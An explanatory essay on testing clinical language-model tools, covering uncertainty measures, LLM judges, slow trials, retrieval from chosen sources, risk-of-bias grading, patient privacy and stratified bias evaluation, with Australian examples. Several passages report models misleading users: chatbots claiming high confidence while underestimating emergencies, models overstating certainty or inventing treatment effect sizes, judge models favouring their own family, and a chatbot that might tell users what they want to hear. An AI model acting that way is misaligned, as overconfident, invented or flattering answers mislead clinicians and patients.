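Suppose a doctor asks a language model ten times how often a patient should take a tablet. If nine answers mean once a day and one means twice, the entropy of the answers, H, is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. If the answers split four, three and three between once, twice and three times a day, H is 1.09, and the doctor should be suspicious. If all ten mean once a day, H is 0, the best possible score, even if the correct dose is twice a day and the model has made the same mistake ten times.

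According to a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group where the developers worked, the method will not catch false facts that a model learned in training, or training that does not fit a new setting. A model that had learned New York practice could therefore give the same unsuitable advice in Broome every time. The method also needs about ten times as much computing as a single answer.

Verspoor also objected that the experiments used one model to answer the questions, another to group the answers, and a third to judge how well the method had worked. She called this "fighting fire with fire" and wrote that testing such a method with yet another LLM "does seem circular, and might be biased", according to Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?* She told Scientific American, in *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, that the paper covered "one little corner of this space".

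Later work supports her concern about bias. McKinney and colleagues note that models can strongly favour answers from their own family, and they recommend using a judging model from a different family and having people check a sample of its decisions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a clinician check a sample, but both of their judging models were among the six being tested. The two judges disagreed on 11.5 per cent of the free-text answers.

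The clinician reviewed 15 of the disputed answers again. For each one, at least one judge had correctly read what the model recommended, but the clinician's own view of the right advice fell within the official answer range for only six. So a second model can probably sort large numbers of answers, but people still have to decide what counts as a good one.

Asking a model to rate its confidence in its answer works even less well. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6 per cent of their ratings, including all 23 cases in which they underestimated an emergency.

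### When the model changes faster than the trial

Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher on the Bean trial, compared testing AI with real users to the clinical trials that new medicines require, according to mivision's *AI Health Chatbots "Risky"*. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a supplier may replace a language model every few months, whereas a drug doesn't change during its trial. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, when people were already using newer models.

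Delay also has drawbacks. Doctors who wait for a useful scribe keep doing the paperwork, and patients who cannot see a doctor may turn to a chatbot anyway. About one in ten Australians had used ChatGPT for health advice in 2024, according to research described in *ChatGPT Health putting lives at risk* (Haxton, 2026). Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited.

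Verspoor, Coiera and Hansen conceded part of this objection in their 2023 "hostage to progress" remark, but hospitals still need evidence. Many of the failures in the Bean trial arose in the interaction between the person and the model, and a model with more medical knowledge will not necessarily fix them.

A useful test also takes less time than the objection implies. The UCLA trial ran for two months, and its results appeared almost eleven months after it ended. A hospital that runs its own trial can act on the results without waiting for a journal.

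McKinney and colleagues describe a sequence of tests that lets a hospital stop early if a tool does badly. The sequence starts with past records, moves to "silent" deployment, in which the tool processes live cases but does not influence care, and ends with a randomised comparison with routine care. They also recommend testing at sites other than the one where developers built the tool. A hospital in Broome could begin with a silent test, which would use its own patients' data without exposing those patients to the tool's mistakes.

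Some health systems have already run short local checks. Kaiser Permanente ran a ten-week pilot before introducing an AI scribe across its eight regions, as its paper *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes. The supplier fixed problems during the evaluation, and each specialty received its own findings. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a smaller pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for two months and checked 356 of its notes for hallucinations, bias, and details wrongly included or omitted. They rated each error by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. A hospital could repeat a check of that size after every major update.

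For a scribe, a randomised trial lasting a few months and regular checks of this kind would come close to what Verspoor asked for in 2023. The objection is stronger for tools that advise on treatment. Penda's randomised trial of AI Consult was too small to detect a modest benefit to patients' health. By the time a hospital network had enrolled enough patients to detect one, the supplier would probably have replaced the model.

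## Which sources and patient data should a clinical model draw on?

Verspoor told RMIT University in September 2024 that general chatbots mixed anecdote with medical literature and could not see patients' records, so their information was of "unclear trustworthiness". She wanted tools that developers could tailor to specific types of clinical question and that others could test for accuracy and robustness, but she did not say how to build them.

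Developers have since dealt with part of this by building some medical tools that search the research literature before they answer and some that can read a patient's record. But models still misreport what good sources say, and giving them access to patient records makes Verspoor's concerns about privacy and bias more pressing.

### Why the mixture matters

The first ChatGPT was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, or about 385 million pages, according to Coiera and colleagues. Training adjusts one set of parameters to fit all of this text. A forum post about a miracle cure and a careful clinical trial can therefore both influence an answer, and the model contains no reliable record of which texts did.

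Coiera and colleagues, including Verspoor, also noticed that conversational agents were changing how people search. A search engine returns a list of documents, and a doctor can see that one comes from a journal and another from a forum. A chatbot merges them into one answer, so the doctor loses that clue, which is a practical reason to worry that chatbots are "story tellers, not truth tellers".

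The complaint about missing records applied more to public chatbots than to products built for hospitals. By 2023, Epic had agreed with Microsoft to add GPT-4 to its record software, which hospitals had used for more than 305 million patients.

### Can a model tell good studies from bad ones?

The medical literature also contains poor studies, so leaving out the anecdotes would not be enough. Researchers deal with this by writing systematic reviews, in which they collect all the studies on a question, judge how far to trust each one and combine the results. A review often takes more than 1,000 hours of work, according to *Automating the Assessment of Quality of Medical Evidence*, AIMedTech's page on a project Verspoor ran with Simon Šuster and Timothy Baldwin.

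One step is to assess each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. For example, patients who know they are getting the new drug may report feeling better. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, has a standard method for this called RoB 2. Reviewers answer "signalling questions" about the trial, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

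In *Zero- and few-shot prompting of generative large language models provides weak assessment* (2024), Šuster, Baldwin and Verspoor tested whether four language models (ChatGPT, another general model and two medical ones) could follow the same instructions. The models scored an F1 of 0.1 to 0.2 on 5,993 judgements, about the same as trivial baselines. Having them answer the signalling questions first did not help. The models tended not to answer "no information" when a paper left something out, according to the team's conference slides, *Automating risk-of-bias assessment with generative AI* (2024).

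The slides also contain some support for targeted tools. On the older version of Cochrane's method, the language models scored between 0.3 and 0.6, while RobotReviewer, a system trained for this one task, scored about 0.7. Fine-tuning a language model (training it further on examples of the task) raised its F1 by about 0.2. The paper appeared a month before Verspoor called for more targeted tools.

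Those models are now outdated. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, on 200 trials. They measured agreement with human reviewers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.27 to 0.39 on the older method but only 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2. However, trained human reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on RoB 2, so the models' low scores are partly due to disagreement among the reviewers they were compared with. The same problem may have lowered the scores in the 2024 study.

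Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, partly avoided this difficulty by checking whether a model's verdicts followed from its own answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.88 per cent on identifying which signalling questions applied, but it stayed consistent from the first question to the final verdict in only 45.13 per cent of cases. Newer models have become very good at recalling medical facts, but applying a long set of rules to a trial is still harder for them. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that in September a model from the company OpenEvidence became the first to score 100 per cent on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark.

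### Answers from a chosen collection

The usual way to control a model's sources is retrieval. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient with kidney disease can take ibuprofen. The software searches a chosen collection, such as national guidelines and journal articles, and passes the most relevant extracts to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer that cites them. This is one form of grounding, which means tying an answer to identified sources. The doctor can check the answer against the cited guideline, and the supplier can add new guidelines without retraining the model.

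OpenEvidence sells this kind of tool to clinicians. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that in July the company added a feature that rates the quality of the literature the tool finds. The ratings use GRADE, a standard framework for judging a body of medical evidence. Šuster, Baldwin, Verspoor and others had already built a research system, EvidenceGRADEr, on the same framework.

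Retrieval makes an answer easier to check but does not make it right. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested this with 268 recent Cochrane reviews. They gave each system the questions the reviews had answered, split its answers into single facts and scored these against the reviews by F1.

OpenEvidence scored 0.522 and Google's AI Overview scored 0.384, although both could find the Cochrane reviews online. About half of OpenEvidence's answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. When the researchers hid the reviews from a separate group of models, which then had to use other sources, the best score in the main test was 0.337. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411.

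Search tools also helped some models much more than others. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.291 to 0.382 but made little difference to GPT-5.1, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with them. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of the models at work, and 18 contained mistakes in combining the evidence. Some models overstated the certainty of very uncertain findings, and some invented the size of a treatment's effect. Poor searching or choice of sources played a part in only six logs. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in a different task, where models that had picked out the right passage still reached the wrong verdict 19 to 40 per cent of the time.

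These results are less alarming than they appear, because a single contradicted fact was enough to count against a long answer, and the two doctors who labelled a sample of facts for correctness agreed on only 69 per cent of them. A doctor can also normally read the Cochrane review, so the scores with the reviews hidden come from a harder task than most clinical searches. But the errors were often about how certain the evidence was, which a doctor needs to know before changing a treatment.

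A source can also be wrong or unsuitable. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists warned against repeating a source's mistakes or quoting trial doses that regulators had not approved. They also valued expert judgements that had no reference, which a tool restricted to published sources would leave out.

### Connecting models to patients' records

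Retrieval can also search a patient's own record, which addresses Verspoor's second complaint. ChatGPT Health lets users link medical records and wellness apps, so its answer to a question about a blood test can draw on earlier results and diagnoses. OpenAI promised to keep these conversations separate from ordinary ChatGPT and not to train its foundation models on them, according to The Conversation's *ChatGPT wants to be your doctor now* (2026).

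When the product launched in January, users could link medical records only in the United States, and Australians had to join a waiting list. Many Australians have incomplete records, because patients and clinicians have been slow to adopt the national system, My Health Record. A model given an incomplete record may respond as if the patient had no allergies or took no other drugs.

A model can get details wrong even when it has the right facts. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a second model scored 103 AI-written summaries for faithfulness and gave 23 of them less than full marks. The researchers read those 23 and found few wholesale inventions. More often, the summary gave a wrong date, put events in the wrong order or drew a conclusion the source did not support. Some had only broken formatting instructions. A wrong date can still matter if a doctor is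 deciding when the next round of chemotherapy is due.

In June, Australia's national health advice service, Healthdirect Australia, announced an assistant that people could use inside ChatGPT (*An AI health assistant Australians can trust*, 2026). If someone writes that they fell and grazed a cheek, the assistant first asks about signs of concussion, using software from Infermedica. It then gives advice from the libraries of healthdirect and its Australian partners, and the user can switch to a nurse at any point. Because the assistant asks the questions, it may avoid some of the failures in the Bean trial, where people left out important symptoms.

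This is close to the targeted tool Verspoor asked for, with known sources and a limited purpose. But when healthdirect announced it, it was still a proof of concept for invited users, and Infermedica's evidence came from other countries. Healthdirect admitted that it could not fully control another company's chatbot, which might confidently state something false or tell users what they wanted to hear.

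### Who sees the data, and what a model remembers

In her July 2023 talk, Verspoor gave two reasons why it is hard to include marginalised groups' data in a model and still protect the people the data describes.

One privacy risk is that a model with many parameters can "memorise" detailed patterns. If a hospital trains a model on its notes, the model may later reproduce part of a note. Removing names may not protect a patient who is the only person in a small town with a rare disease. Members of small groups are easier to recognise, and a model is also most likely to lack their data.

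An algorithm can also infer information that the hospital has removed. Suppose a hospital deletes race and income from its records but keeps postcodes. If most people in one postcode are poor, the algorithm can use the postcode as a substitute for income. Deleting postcodes as well would remove useful information, such as how far a patient lives from a hospital.

Retrieval reduces the risk of memorisation, because the software can fetch a record when a doctor needs it without training the model on it. OpenAI's promise not to train on ChatGPT Health data also reduces this risk. But a model that isn't trained on these patients' data will not get better at treating people like them, so the problem of representation remains.

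Patient data can also leave a hospital when no model is being trained on it. In November, ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reported that Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into it. Monument's chief information officer then faced objections to the block. Clinicians had good reason to want the tool, since including a patient's details in a question gets a more useful answer. OpenEvidence was also hard to keep out because so many clinicians used it, 952,008 in the United States between January 2024 and June 2026.

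On 4 December, OpenEvidence offered American health systems free integration with their electronic health records (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer includes institutional privacy agreements, and the tool can tailor its evidence to the patient's record (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). Such agreements give hospitals more control than they have when doctors paste in records on their own, but they don't remove the risk, because the supplier will handle far more patients' data than one doctor could type in.

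### Bias that an average can hide

In her slides, Verspoor summed up the problem of bias as "bias in, bias out" and asked "WHO is your data?" She wanted stratified evaluation instead of an average score, so that a tool's accuracy is reported separately for each group of patients.

| Group | Patients | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Smaller group | 100 | 60 | 60% |
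| Everyone | 1,000 | 915 | 91.5% |

The tool is wrong for 40 per cent of the smaller group and 5 per cent of the larger one, although its average accuracy looks good. A second tool that was 90 per cent accurate for both groups would have a lower average, so a hospital that looked only at averages would reject it.

Stratified evaluation needs enough patients in each group. With 100 patients, a measured accuracy of 60 per cent means the true accuracy is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. With only ten, it could be anywhere from about 30 to over 80 per cent. So a hospital that withholds a small group's records to protect privacy makes it harder to discover that a tool fails that group.

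Current models still have this problem. *Same child, different risk* reports demographic bias in how seven models from four countries answered questions about childhood obesity. The researchers used standard prompts to compare the answers directly, but wrote them all in English, so the results may not apply to other languages.

Verspoor had studied a less obvious form of bias, in software that grades medical research. In *Promoting Fairness in Classification of Quality of Medical Evidence* (2023), Šuster, Baldwin and Verspoor tested whether EvidenceGRADEr and a second system, which assessed single trials, were equally likely to recognise good evidence whatever the participants' sex or the area of medicine. The systems recognised between 47 and 84 per cent of good evidence, depending on the medical area. If such a system misses good research in urology, for example, urology patients may not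 benefit from that research.

Šuster and colleagues then tried several methods of correcting the bias. None worked every time, and greater fairness often came with lower accuracy. In one case the fairness score improved because the system got worse for everyone. The share of good research it recognised fell by about four percentage points for studies of men and for studies of women, and by about one point for studies of both sexes together. The researchers thought this "levelling down" was unlikely to be acceptable in practice. They suggested setting a minimum level of performance for each group, or correcting the system only for groups with poor results, but had not tested either. A hospital should therefore check each group's accuracy before and after a correction, because a single fairness score, like an average, may not show that results have got worse for some groups.

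### Should Australia build its own models?

If a model needs local sources and data from local patients, it matters who can change it. In 2023, Coiera and colleagues called for "algorithmic sovereignty" and rejected the view that Australia could simply adopt the best foreign products, writing that "nothing is further from the truth". But their definition covered modifying AI as well as producing it, so adapting a foreign model counts if Australians have the skills and access to do it.

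The case for adapting a foreign model is fairly strong. Such a model already has general medical knowledge, and local developers can add Australian guidelines through retrieval. The risk-of-bias work suggests that fine-tuning can also improve a model on a narrow task. Healthdirect is relying on adaptation, using a foreign chatbot and triage software with its own content and clinical rules, and keeping control over data.

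Its difficulties also support part of the 2023 argument. Healthdirect can change its library but not the model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI could alter that model at any time. A hospital has more control over an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that others can run and modify it. Some open-weight models are now competitive. With web access, GLM-5.2 scored 0.469 in Jung and colleagues' test, higher than every system in the main comparison except OpenAI's o3-deep-research. But several open-weight models did very badly on Huang and colleagues' consistency test, so a hospital would have to choose carefully.

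Coiera and colleagues did not estimate what it would cost to build Australian models or to adapt foreign ones. For most clinical uses, adapting a foreign model seems the better first step, because it can meet local needs without repeating the most expensive part of building one. An Australian hospital could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own computers and avoid sending records overseas. The hospital would then be responsible for making sure the model did not memorise its patients' details.
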